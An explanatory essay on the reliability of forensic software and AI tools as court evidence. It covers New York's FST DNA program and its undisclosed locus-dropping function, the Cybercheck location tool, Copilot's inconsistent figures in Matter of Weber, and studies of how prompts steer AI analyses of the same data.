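A rival program can reveal mistakes that a developer's own tests miss. In 2021, researchers comparing STRmix with the open-source program EuroForMix found a coding error in how EuroForMix handled stutter. Users with opposing interests can also expose mistakes. According to the government's expert in *Anderson*, more than 250 criminal defence teams have used TrueAllele, and a defence expert has a strong incentive to publicise a failure. Developers can also test their programs on a public collection of nearly 25,000 DNA profiles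 from known people, which lets outsiders compare the results.

The shop owner's program has none of this history. Its only user wants it to print "match", and if it fails on someone else's recordings, nobody will find out. New York's highest court raised a similar objection to the city's in-house DNA program in *People v. Williams* (2020), calling it "an invitation to bias" for a program's sole developer to also be its sole user (*The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, 2022).

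He can make up for some of this before trial. He could run his program on the forensic_eval_01 recordings and compare its results with those of other systems. His expert could also calibrate an open-code system such as E3FS3 for calls that are short and shouted, then run it on the call and the voicemail. If that system gave a likelihood ratio of 3 and his own program gave 40,000, he would have to explain the difference before a judge could rely on either figure.

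## Reading the code: New York's in-house DNA program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which does the city's forensic DNA testing, wrote its own program for DNA mixtures, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it on new cases for almost six years. Unlike the shop owner's program, FST had a large validation study and a state commission's approval, but it too was used only by its maker. Six months after the commission approved FST, the office began using a changed version, and nobody outside the office knew about the change until a defence expert read the code in 2016.

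### How the office built and tested FST

The office began work in 2009, when TrueAllele was the only comparable program on sale. *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a trial judge's ruling that summarises months of expert testimony, describes the development in detail. FST considered only whether each peak was present, not its height. To set the drop-out rates, the office's scientists copied more than 2,000 samples from known donors and counted the missing alleles. The program chose a rate based partly on how much DNA the laboratory had measured in the sample. The analyst had to enter the number of contributors, up to three.

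For the validation study, the office made 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA. Some came from blood and cheek swabs, others from objects several people had handled, such as a computer mouse. Staff compared the mixtures with their contributors and with 1,246 other people. Of more than half a million comparisons with non-contributors, 163 (0.03%) gave a likelihood ratio above 1. A subcommittee of DNA scientists heard the office's presentations at four meetings and asked for extra work before it agreed. The state's Commission on Forensic Science approved the program in December 2010.

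Dan Krane, a biologist who testified for the defence in *Burrus*, called the 0.03% rate generally pretty good but doubted that it applied to every case. The office never presented a separate rate for samples with less than 25 picograms of DNA, in which alleles drop out most often, though it later used FST on such samples.

### The change in 2011

FST went into use on 7 April 2011. The next day it produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. The office took the program offline and found that a programmer making unrelated, partly cosmetic changes had deleted a few words from a line of code. The deletion made FST use the wrong drop-out rates for some amounts of DNA. The office restored the tested code, and Adele Mitchell, one of the two scientists in charge of the project, added a function to prevent negative ratios. FST returned to casework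 in June.

At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the observed alleles. If the total was 97% or more in any of four reference populations (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), FST left that locus out of the calculation. The total can exceed 100%, partly because laboratories assign a minimum frequency to very rare alleles. A program that subtracts the total from 100% to find the frequency of all other alleles would then get a negative number. But John Buckleton of STRmix, who testified for the prosecution in *Burrus*, did not think this had caused the negative ratio. If he was right, the office's other repairs had already fixed the fault and the function was unnecessary.

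Although alleles that common fit almost everyone, leaving out such a locus removes evidence in favour of a defendant whose own alleles are missing there. Suppose 14 loci give a combined likelihood ratio of 2,000, and the fifteenth, where his alleles are missing, gives 0.1. The ratio for all 15 is 200. Leaving out the fifteenth raises it to 2,000, which moves the evidence that he contributed from "strong" to "very strong" on the office's verbal scale. If the fifteenth locus had given a ratio of 3 instead, leaving it out would have helped him.

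The office checked the new version by rerunning some of the validation samples and comparing 1,246 non-contributors, but it did not repeat the full validation or tell the commission. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, defended this in a 2017 affidavit, saying that the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program". Craig O'Connor, another assistant director, later testified that the changes met the field's definition of a material modification, one that may have a consequential effect on results, but that the check had been sufficient. Lien's position is hard to accept, because a rule for discarding evidence is part of a method. The office's published description of FST also left out the function. Mitchell told Buckleton that the mention of it had been lost during editing, which Buckleton found plausible. An outside audit in 2012 recorded no software upgrades since 2010.

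From 2011 to 2017 the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations. It refused to show defence experts the code, even under a protective order forbidding them to share it. Around 2014 it gave the software to two outside scientists, but neither managed to install it. In 2016 a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the office to give the code to the defence. The defence's expert, computer scientist Nathan Adams, then found the function. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* calls this the first outside review of FST's source code. In late 2017 the judge unsealed the code, and the news organisation ProPublica published it. By then the office had switched to STRmix for new cases.

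Buckleton and the statistician James Curran, another prosecution witness, argued that nobody had hidden the function, because a comment in the code explained it clearly. The comment is good evidence that the programmers weren't trying to deceive anyone who read the code, but it did not help defendants, because the office would not let their experts see the code.

### An independent test of the function

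Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, 2019) ran FST on the office's own 439 mixtures with and without the function to measure its effect. FST left out at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures, or 24%. The researchers compared every mixture with its known contributors, and compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it.

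The table shows their results. A wrong answer is a ratio below 1 for a contributor or above 1 for a non-contributor. The last two rows show how many results changed category on the office's verbal scale.

| | Contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Wrong answers without the function | 255 | 23 |
| Wrong answers with the function | 257 | 23 |
| Moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
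| Moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |

The function hardly changed the number of wrong answers, but it changed which people got them. It created five false inclusions and removed five others. Only 36 of the 1,245 results for contributors changed category, and all 36 were among the 206 that were between 1/1,000 and 1,000 in at least one version. The function therefore mattered most where the evidence was weak or moderate and a jury might have been undecided.

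Matthews and colleagues note that their false inclusion rate of 0.08% was higher than the 0.03% in the office's study. The function can't have caused the difference, because the rate was the same without it. A more likely cause is that they tested only mixtures that had triggered the function. Such mixtures tend to contain many common alleles, so more people who didn't contribute DNA appear to match them.

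Matthews and co-authors found no evidence that the office had deliberately tried to disadvantage defendants, but they criticised its willingness to put in "sloppy fixes". Curran, Buckleton and others reprogrammed FST for a separate study and concluded that the function was not uniformly prejudicial to defendants. Matthews' co-authors included defence lawyers and Krane, whose consulting firm works almost entirely for the defence, while Buckleton and Curran testified for the prosecution. Because the two teams had opposing interests, their agreement on this point is more convincing than either study alone.

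In *Burrus*, Matthews testified that the function tended to make contributors look less likely to have contributed and non-contributors look more likely to have done so. The category changes support this for contributors but not for non-contributors, whose results moved towards exclusion, the right answer, more often than towards inclusion. Under cross-examination, she accepted that the function had favoured neither side overall on the office's mixtures.

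A defendant can't tell from that average whether the function raised the ratio in his own case, and FST did not alert its users when it left out a locus. In *Burrus*, Buckleton checked the DNA data and found that the function had not been triggered, but before 2016 no defence expert would have known to make that check.

### People v. Williams

A jury convicted Cadman Williams over a fatal shooting in the Bronx in 2008. The office had found a mixture of DNA on the gun, and FST calculated that the sample from the handle was 125 million times more probable if Williams and an unknown person had contributed than if two unknown people had. Because there was so little DNA, the laboratory had used extra copying cycles, a technique called low copy number testing. Williams asked the trial judge to exclude both the technique and FST, or at least to hold a *Frye* hearing on whether scientists generally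 accepted them. The judge refused, relying on earlier rulings and, for FST, on the subcommittee's approval.

In *People v Williams*, Fahey (2020) wrote for four of the seven judges on New York's highest court that the trial judge should have held a hearing on both. The prosecution had argued that FST only combined accepted mathematical tools. Fahey thought this argument might have been enough if the only question were whether the formulas were accepted, but the office alone controlled the program and other scientists couldn't examine it. The April 2011 fault shows why accepted formulas are not enough, because FST had applied them to the wrong drop-out rates.

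Fahey accepted that the subcommittee's approval could be some evidence of general acceptance. But he called it an "insular endorsement" that could not replace scrutiny by the wider scientific community, and noted that some of the reviewers worked for the agency that had developed the program. He wanted support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance". Ranajit Chakraborty, a scientist who had voted for FST, later said he would have voted against it had he known what he had since learned. In 2017 the subcommittee, by then made up mostly of new members, reviewed a complaint from defence organisations about the change to FST. It found no merit in the complaint but did not decide whether the change was material.

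Prosecutors could also cite about ten trial rulings in favour of low copy number testing, but Fahey found that they all relied on a single earlier decision, which had not properly examined whether scientists accepted the technique. The rulings were therefore not independent endorsements.

Chief Judge DiFiore and two colleagues agreed that Williams should have had a hearing but objected to the majority's "pejorative view" of the office. She gave much more weight to the commission, which the legislature had created to oversee forensic laboratories. Her main concern was that the sample from the trigger contained only 17.2 picograms of DNA, while the office seemed to have validated its method for such mixtures only down to 25 picograms. Her objection is more useful for judging a particular result, because outside approval would not show that the program works on smaller samples than anyone has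 tested. But the majority was right not to rely on the commission alone, since the commission could not review a change that the office never reported.

The conviction stood because the judges considered the error harmless. The jury had seen video of the shooting and heard an eyewitness, and a former girlfriend had testified that Williams made her hide the gun. In the companion case, *People v Foster-Bey* (New York Court of Appeals, 2020), the judges found the same error and again upheld the conviction, because eyewitnesses had seen the defendant shoot a police officer and he had admitted it. Both decisions still required closer scrutiny of FST, as the defendants had asked.

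### Thompson and Burrus

New York's trial courts, which are called the Supreme Court, have disagreed about whether FST passes *Frye*. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded it in *People v. Collins* (2015) after a long hearing. In October 2017 he excluded it again in the cases of three men charged with possessing guns, and he published his reasons two years later in *People v. Thompson*. He acknowledged that the great majority of the state's judges had disagreed with him.

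Dwyer objected mainly that FST's ratio depended on the number of contributors the analyst assumed, and that nobody told jurors how likely that number was to be right. In one of the three cases, an analyst had assumed three contributors and FST gave a ratio of 52.4 million. When the office reanalysed the mixture with STRmix, it found four contributors, which was too many for the office to calculate a ratio. In another case, the estimated number of contributors rose from two to three, and the ratio increased by many orders of magnitude. A program could give a misleading ratio even if its arithmetic was correct, because the analyst might have miscounted the contributors.

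He also noted that most programs estimate drop-out from the heights of the peaks, while FST used the total amount of DNA. A Texas commission had criticised a related practice at Austin's police laboratory as scientifically invalid. The office had also chosen only three people to represent Asia in some of its calculations. Dwyer did not decide whether any of these methods was wrong, because under *Frye* it was enough that scientists seriously disputed them.

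In *Burrus*, Judge Danny Chun reached the opposite conclusion after hearing eight witnesses in 2022. James Burrus was charged with the 1980 killing of a woman. A sample from under her fingernail contained 19 picograms of DNA, and FST gave a ratio of 476 million in favor of Burrus having contributed to it. Chun found that most laboratories now used some kind of probabilistic genotyping, that the office had published its validation, and that the prosecution's experts had answered the criticisms. He left the 97% function and the small amount of DNA for the jury to consider.

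The best evidence for the ratio came from Buckleton, who reanalysed the sample with LRmix, a similar program by other developers. With his preferred settings, LRmix gave 3.2 billion for two contributors and 2.2 billion for three, both higher than FST's figure. This was a good check for a gross calculation error, but weaker evidence that the method works on only 19 picograms of DNA, because the two programs share a basic approach. Krane, however, thought the sample could easily contain DNA from four people.

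Chun declined to follow *State v. Rochat*, in which a New Jersey appeals court had held that FST was not generally accepted because only the office had used and examined it. He answered that FST had been peer reviewed. But O'Connor had told him that no other laboratory had tested the program, and Matthews and colleagues had reused the office's mixtures instead of making new ones. The New Jersey decision fits Fahey's demand for disinterested support better than Chun's decision does.

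### Trade secrets and the defendant's request

A city agency that uses a program only for its own casework has little commercial reason to keep the code secret. Companies have more to lose, because a rival could copy their work. According to Matthews and colleagues, some legal scholars and defence lawyers reply that a defendant's right to confront the evidence should outweigh a company's interest in secrecy, and that a company whose product courts already accept has a valuable head start anyway.

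In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California trial judge had ordered the disclosure of TrueAllele's code and excluded the program's results when its developer refused. An appeals court reversed the order. It held that Martell Chubbs had received extensive information about the method and had not shown that he needed the code to test the program's reliability.

New York's highest court also refused access to TrueAllele's code in *Wakefield*. The prosecution did not possess the code, so the ordinary disclosure rules then in force did not cover it, and DiFiore found that John Wakefield had never shown the trial judge a particular need for it. Wakefield also argued that the code was a witness against him that he had a constitutional right to confront. The court agreed that TrueAllele's report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it for the prosecution. But it held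 that nobody can cross-examine code, and that Wakefield had been able to question TrueAllele's developer, Perlin.

Questioning the developer is useful only if the developer knows about the problem and the lawyer knows what to ask. According to Matthews and colleagues, the 97% function contradicted earlier sworn testimony about how FST worked. A lawyer who had never heard of the function would have had no reason to challenge that testimony.

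In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defendant's experts be given access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. It told judges weighing such requests to consider how well expert testimony supports the request, how specific the request is, and whether an order can protect the company's secrets. The court also pointed to problems that outsiders had found in other DNA programs, including FST.

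*Chubbs* and the trial judge's ruling in *Wakefield* came before anyone outside the office had read FST's code, and *Pickett* came after. A court can reasonably require a defendant to show a particular need by explaining why the program matters to the case and what an expert would look for. Requiring him to identify the fault in advance is unreasonable, because Adams could not have described the 97% function before he read the code. The approach in *Pickett* avoids this problem and still gives the company some protection.

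Even a court order may not produce the version of the code that was used in a case. Perlin testified that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions and that his team had made no effort to preserve the earlier ones. An expert who reads the current version can't be sure it behaves like the version that produced an old result.

### Whether testing makes code review unnecessary

Perlin told the trial judge in *Wakefield* that validating the code was "not needed", because the important question was whether the system gave reliable results. Buckleton made a similar argument from experience. STRmix's developers had disclosed 14 coding faults, all found by testing, and he had never seen anyone find a fault by reading code. He did not consider FST an exception, because the function at issue was a deliberate choice, not an error.

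The independent test partly supports them. Adding the function did not make FST give false inclusions more often, so someone who wanted only the average error rate would have learned little from the code. But the office completed its validation before adding the function, so its study did not test the revised program. The developer would not have identified the function as a fault through testing either, because it worked as intended.

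The April fault also shows the risk of relying on tests. Analysts noticed it because the ratio was negative. If the deleted words had instead turned a ratio of 4,000 into one of 40 million, the office might have reported the false ratio in court.

With a working copy of the program, outsiders could have detected the change without seeing any code. In 2012 the office handed over its validation data on paper in the *Collins* litigation. The defence could have used a working copy to rerun the mixtures in that data and seen that some of the ratios no longer matched. It would still have needed the code to find out why. An opponent should therefore ask for the program, the test data and the code together.

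Reading code without running it is slow and can miss many faults. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to read it. An AI model can do much of this reading far faster, but an expert should run the program to confirm any suspected fault.

A reviewer may also find an assumption without being able to tell whether it is right. The office set FST's drop-out rates below its measured rates, believing that this favoured defendants. Eli Shapiro, a former assistant director there, testified in an earlier case that it did not always do so. The earlier example of a locus with peaks at 12, 14 and 16 supports him. For a suspect with alleles 16 and 18, lowering the drop-out rate from 20% to 2% cuts the likelihood ratio from 2.1 to 0.28. But for a suspect with 14 and 16, both of which appear in the sample, it raises the ratio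 from 10.4 to 13.8. A reviewer could find the lower rate in the code, but only tests on known samples could show whether it was accurate.

### Software standards

Matthews and Adams wanted FST to meet IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for verifying and validating software. The standard requires the people who check the software to be more independent of its developers as the possible harm increases. For the most serious uses, they should be technically separate from the developers, report to different managers and have a separate budget. Matthews put FST in this category because its errors could contribute to a long prison sentence.

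The prosecution replied that no forensic body required the standard, and that neither STRmix nor TrueAllele met it. Buckleton thought the office had probably come close, because it had hired a private company to write the code. But the company's programmers worked inside the office. The office also designed the method, ran the validation and used the results, so hiring the company didn't make the testing independent.

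### What a formal proof can establish

Formal verification goes further than code review. Someone writes a precise specification of what the software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. This used to be impractical for almost all programs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI assistants can now write some of these proofs.

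A proof could have helped with FST. If the specification had required every drop-out rate to be between zero and one, trying to prove that the program met this requirement could have exposed the deleted words before the office used it in casework. A specification requiring FST to use every locus with data would have ruled out the 97% function. The office could instead have included the function in the specification and proved that FST applied it correctly. The commission would then at least have had a short document to examine, as long as the office disclosed it.

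No such proof could show that 97% was a sensible limit, that drop-out depends on the amount of DNA in the way the office assumed, or that an analyst had counted the contributors correctly. Those are claims about DNA and the people who analyse it, so only evidence from samples can support them.

The shop owner could similarly ask an AI assistant to prove that his program reads both recordings to the end and prints "match" only when the score exceeds the threshold. This would rule out the bug that ignores half of every recording. If a neural network produces the score, the proof would cover the code that runs the network, but it would not show whether the network can tell two angry men's voices apart.

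## Repeating the result: records, changing versions and language models

The partner's expert installs the shop owner's program, runs it on the same call and voicemail, and gets "no match, 61%", where the owner got "match, 94%". One of them may have made a mistake, but they may also have run slightly different programs without knowing it. The owner might have trimmed the voicemail first, or the developers of his speech library might have released a new version since. The program might also pick short clips from each recording at random, using a starting number called a seed, and a different seed would select different clips.

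### What an opponent needs to rerun an analysis

| What the owner should hand over | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The original recordings and his edited copies | The expert can't tell whether his editing changed the score |
| The code, libraries and model, with their versions | The same command runs a different program |
| The settings, including the threshold | The same score leads to a different verdict |
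| The exact prompts and any files he uploaded with them | The expert has to guess the wording, which can change a chatbot's answer |
| The random seeds | Nobody can tell chance variation from a mistake |
| Intermediate outputs, such as the clips and raw scores | The expert sees that two results differ, but not where they diverged |
| A log of every run, including the ones he discarded | "Match" may have been the usual result or the tenth attempt |

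He could supply most of this as a copy of his whole software setup, with one command that repeats the analysis. He should first ask somebody else to run it on another computer. When New York's DNA laboratory gave FST to two outside scientists, neither managed to install it.

A repeatable result may still be wrong. The five-hertz pitch program gives the same answer every time, and it is nearly useless. Suppose the owner uploads the two recordings to a chatbot ten times, and it answers "same speaker" seven times. Those seven answers measure only how consistent the chatbot is on this pair. They don't justify telling the jury that it is 70% sure. If recordings of two different men get seven such answers as often as two recordings of the same man, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is worthless. To find out, he would have to test many pairs with known answers in the same way, ten times each.

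Some variation between runs is harmless. Many good statistical programs draw random samples, so their figures differ slightly each time, and a likelihood ratio that varies between 17 and 19 makes no practical difference. But if the tool's conclusion changes from run to run, its owner should report how often, because a jury that hears about only one run will think the result is more certain than it is.

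### Cybercheck

An opponent can't repeat an analysis if its maker threw away the data. Global Intelligence, a small Canadian company, sold US police a service called Cybercheck that kept almost none of the data behind its findings. Although Cybercheck was commercial rather than homemade, nobody outside the company could see how it reached a result. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) traces its use through court filings, testimony and police records.

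The company claimed that Cybercheck could place a person at a location, now or years ago, using only public information. Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified that the process was fully automatic. An investigator entered basic case details, and more than 700 algorithms gathered a person's names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers into a "cyber profile". The system then reported which wireless networks the profile had contacted, with a place, time and accuracy percentage.

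In August 2020 gunmen in Akron, Ohio, fired on a car and killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but location records from Sprint and Google did not place him or his devices at the scene. Two years later a Cybercheck report placed him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report had the wrong date. The shooting happened on 2 August, but a police employee had apparently asked about 20 August. Cybercheck also produced a second report with the correct date, and everything else in it was identical, including the time of day, the network devices and the 93.13%.

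The company stood by both reports and said that finding the same device at the same place on another date was not uncommon. It is much more likely that the date had little to do with how the system produced its result than that Mendoza returned at exactly the same time 18 days later. If Cybercheck would have placed him there whatever date someone typed, the report was no evidence that he was there on 2 August. The typing mistake was an accidental test, which a defence expert with access to such a tool could repeat on purpose by entering several wrong dates or the name of someone known to have been elsewhere.

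Nobody could settle the question from the underlying data. Mosher testified that Cybercheck did not record where its data came from, how it connected items or how it calculated its accuracy figures. He said that keeping everything would take zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). That is a good reason not to copy everything the system searched, but Cybercheck could still have kept the few records that supported a finding. A log entry showing that a phone contacted a router would take up perhaps a few hundred bytes.

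Mosher also said that a skilled investigator could get the same results from the report. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, doubted this after reviewing Cybercheck reports for Wired. Lee said that an analyst could learn that a device had contacted a network only by intercepting the signal or getting into the device or the network's logs, none of which is public. In another Akron murder case, the defence's experts could not find the social media accounts that the Cybercheck report cited, according to a defence filing that NBC News describes in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database.

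### The accuracy claims and the disputed testimony

Mosher testified that Cybercheck's conclusions in that second Akron case were 98.2% accurate, but the filing does not explain how the figure was calculated. At the murder trial of Adarus Black in 2022, he said that about 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had produced only one wrong answer. This claim has the same flaw as the FBI examiner's claim of one error in 11 million, because it assumes that every mistake is found.

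Police who used Cybercheck described other failures to Wired or in emails that Wired obtained. An email provider told Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation that an address in one report had never existed. Detectives in Aurora, Colorado, visited a house where Cybercheck had reported a router, but a resident of more than 20 years had never owned one by that name. But the Aurora police also said that Cybercheck had helped in two of five cases, though neither had led to an arrest. An Illinois sergeant received a promising lead about an abducted girl but could not use it to get a search warrant, because it came with no supporting evidence.

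Mosher's accounts of his record are also disputed. In two Akron cases he testified that nobody had peer-reviewed Cybercheck, and in a third he said that the University of Saskatchewan had. A university spokesman told NBC News that the school had a research contract with the company, but that nobody had submitted the work for review. Mosher also told a Colorado court that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. According to the defence filing, Canadian officials said that he had testified in neither, and that nobody had been charged in one of them.

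Defence lawyers accused Mosher of lying under oath. An Ohio prosecutor attributed the discrepancy to "a lost-in-translation issue", and the company said Mosher had felt he should mention every kind of involvement with a court. In 2024 the Summit County Sheriff's Office, whose area includes Akron, confirmed that it was investigating whether he had lied under oath.

### Which verdicts stood

Wired and NBC News report these outcomes as of 2024:

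| Defendant | What happened to the Cybercheck evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adarus Black and Salah Mahdi, Ohio | The jury heard it and the defence did not challenge it | Murder convictions, upheld on appeal |
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Prosecutors withdrew it two days before a *Daubert* hearing | Guilty plea, at least 15 years in prison |
| Javion Rankin, Ohio | A judge excluded it after Mosher refused to disclose the method | Prosecutors appealed |
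| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Prosecutors withdrew it halfway through a *Daubert* hearing | Convicted without it, life in prison |
| Unnamed defendant, Colorado | Prosecutors had planned to use it | Charges dropped |

Summit County's prosecutors also withdrew reports in three more murder cases, and a New York judge excluded Cybercheck in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown it to be reliable or well accepted. In September 2024 an Ohio appeals court held that a trial judge had wrongly excluded the reports, but for reasons unrelated to whether the tool worked. The Texas hearing, the only *Daubert* hearing on Cybercheck up to then, ended before the defence could cross-examine Mosher. By that time nobody could locate the wireless printer that the report on Cerna relied on.

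Flagg Lanzinger's opinion in *State v. Black* (2024) affirmed Black's conviction for the drive-by shooting of an 18-year-old woman. Black's lawyers had not challenged Cybercheck at trial, and appeals courts normally consider only objections raised there, apart from obvious errors, so the opinion does not amount to approval of the tool. The county's chief counsel told Wired that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had found some of the same things as Cybercheck. That is some reassurance about the verdicts but weak evidence for the tool, because investigators had entered details of the case before it produced a report.

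### Three answers from Copilot

A litigant who uses a chatbot can lose the record by not saving it. In a New York trust dispute, Owen Weber argued that his aunt, as trustee, should have sold a house in the Bahamas and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss and used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check the calculations. The judge's decision, *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), records that Ranson could not remember what he had typed, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

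Judge Schopf then used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The first figure also differed from Ranson's. Schopf acknowledged that the variations were not large but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

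This question has one right answer, which anyone can calculate from the fund's published returns, so at least two of the three figures were wrong. They differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in an estimate of something uncertain, but all three could also have been wrong by 10%. Calculating the answer in a spreadsheet would have revealed such an error, while asking again would not.

Even the correct figure would not have helped Weber much. Ranson calculated damages from a date more than three years before the trust owned the house, and he used the Vanguard fund as a stand-in for the trust's investments. He admitted that the standard method in his field required more work, which he had not done because it cost too much. Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages estimate for reasons like these before turning to Copilot.

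Schopf nevertheless held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing. Because he had rejected Ranson's opinion on other grounds, other judges could treat this as advice. Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, disliked the idea of a special rule for AI. He argued that an expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to disclose it so that the other side can check the assumptions, and that an expert who asks a chatbot should disclose the queries for the same reason. His approach is simpler and avoids arguments about what counts as AI.

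A federal judge in New York was more lenient in 2025. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a lawsuit by a man injured when the head came off an axe. His expert had used ChatGPT to confirm a proposed safer design, and the judge refused to exclude the testimony under Rule 702. Ranson had also used a chatbot only as a check, so the two rulings are easier to reconcile if the judge looks mainly at the expert's own work. A chatbot's agreement adds little to that work unless the expert saved the question, since a leading question can get a chatbot to agree with almost anything.

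### When AI agents analyse the same data

Litigants increasingly ask a model to do a whole analysis, such as estimating lost profits from a company's accounts. Researchers had already shown that human teams often reach conflicting conclusions from the same data, and in 2026 several groups ran similar experiments with AI.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) covers six models, two prompt styles and four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Results differed even between runs with identical settings. Some differences came from very small choices, such as how the code sorted records with the same date, which determined the one it counted as first. The models wrote their code in a single attempt, without running it and fixing errors, so the study may not show how much newer agents vary.

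In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), each AI agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The researchers varied the model and the framing of the prompt. The estimates varied widely on all three datasets, and independent runs often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents differed in how many variables they controlled for, which kind of regression they used and whether they pooled several years of data. A competent economist could defend many of these choices.

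The choice of model greatly affects the results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports on 150 agents that used Anthropic's Claude Code to test six hypotheses about trading in one stock market fund. Their results varied in much the same way as those of human teams. But each model tended to use particular measures, so much of the variation was between models. A party that runs one model 50 times and gets similar answers may therefore have learned only which measures that model tends to use.

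A prompt can also push an analysis toward a chosen conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instructed AI agents to adopt particular outlooks, or personas. In political science, public health, psychology and biology, these instructions alone led agents to different and often opposite conclusions from the same data, in line with their assigned beliefs. Forty-two human research teams had earlier studied one of the datasets, on immigration, and their estimates differed according to their ideology. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between ideologies.

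The biased reports were hard to detect. Independent AI reviewers judged the methods acceptable in 86% of them, and a majority of human experts judged them acceptable in 78%. The reviewers saw only the final reports, which are also what an opponent usually sees first. If reviewers with no stake in the result accept most of these reports, a lawyer is unlikely to find the problem by reading a report more closely.

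### Choosing the favourable run

Suppose the shop owner also claims lost profits and asks an agent to estimate them. On average, two runs in ten give a figure above $1 million. If he runs it ten times, he has about an 89% chance of getting at least one such figure.

He can then offer that run, with its code and data, and the partner's expert can repeat it exactly, but doing so won't reveal the other runs. The partner could find a run that favours him in the same way, and the jury would see two careful reports without knowing which figure was typical.

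A party's expert can also ask a language model directly for the conclusion the party wants. The manufacturer 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, as an expert in a $61 million lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, which killed three people. Plaintiffs alleged that 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that Autenrieth used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report, after asking it for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

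The plaintiffs' lawyers became suspicious when they found a five-page "citation overlay" that looked AI-generated. Pretrial questioning of Autenrieth stopped for three hours while he collected 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). He had charged $90,000 for a 30-page report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September 2026 that, according to the plaintiffs, ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report.

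The prompt removes the reason for trusting an expert's conclusion, which is that he might have reached a different one. It does not prove that 3M was at fault, because a biased request can still produce a correct argument. The lawyers could show the bias only because the logs still existed. An expert who had deleted his conversations, or typed the same request into a private account, might have kept his credibility.

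### Fixed plans, frozen models and full logs

The owner can limit his own discretion by writing the plan before he sees any results. The plan should give the exact prompt, the model, the settings, the number of runs and a rule for combining them, such as reporting the median and the full range. The prompt should state the question without saying who is asking or which answer would help. If he plans ten runs and reports all ten, readers can see that a figure above $1 million appeared in only two of them.

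A plan can't anticipate every choice an agent makes. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Bertran and colleagues compared the choices in AI analyses with a list prepared in advance. About a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit the list, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. The owner should therefore save the code from every run as well as the settings, so the partner's expert can find such decisions.

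Miao and colleagues suggest using the variation rather than only suppressing it. In their method, Agentic Bootstrap, agents try many plausible analyses and log each one. A court-appointed expert could do this with a neutral prompt and several models. If 95 of 100 analyses put the lost profits below $400,000, the owner would need to explain his $1 million figure. The majority could still be wrong, for example if every agent relied on the same false invoice, so the expert would also have to check the data.

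A party who keeps a log can leave runs out of it. For example, the owner could experiment on a second account and start the official log once he knows which prompt works. The judge could reduce this risk by making him swear that the log is complete, or by having the partner's expert supply the prompt. Having a neutral person run the final analysis is safer still, for the same reasons as in a blind test.

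### Models that change before the trial

A lawsuit can last for years, and the company that hosts a chatbot may update or withdraw the model in that time. If it does, the partner's expert can't repeat the owner's request on the model that answered it. She can run a newer one, but if the answer differs, she won't know whether the old model was wrong, the new one is wrong, or the answer would have varied between runs of the old model anyway. The new model also needs its own validation test, because results for the old one don't carry over.

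The owner can avoid most of these problems by using the hosted model to write an ordinary program, saving that program, and running it to produce the evidence. Once he has fixed the code, data, libraries and seeds, the result no longer depends on whether the model still exists. This works well for lost profits, where a short script can do the arithmetic. For a task that needs the model itself, he could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, and give the partner the same files. Even then he should report several runs, because identical settings don't guarantee identical output.

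If an analyst used a hosted model that is no longer available, the saved prompts and answers are still useful because an expert can check the answers against other evidence. If the analyst didn't save them, nobody can reconstruct what happened, and the judge has a good reason to find that the analyst has not shown that the method was applied reliably, as Rule 702 requires.

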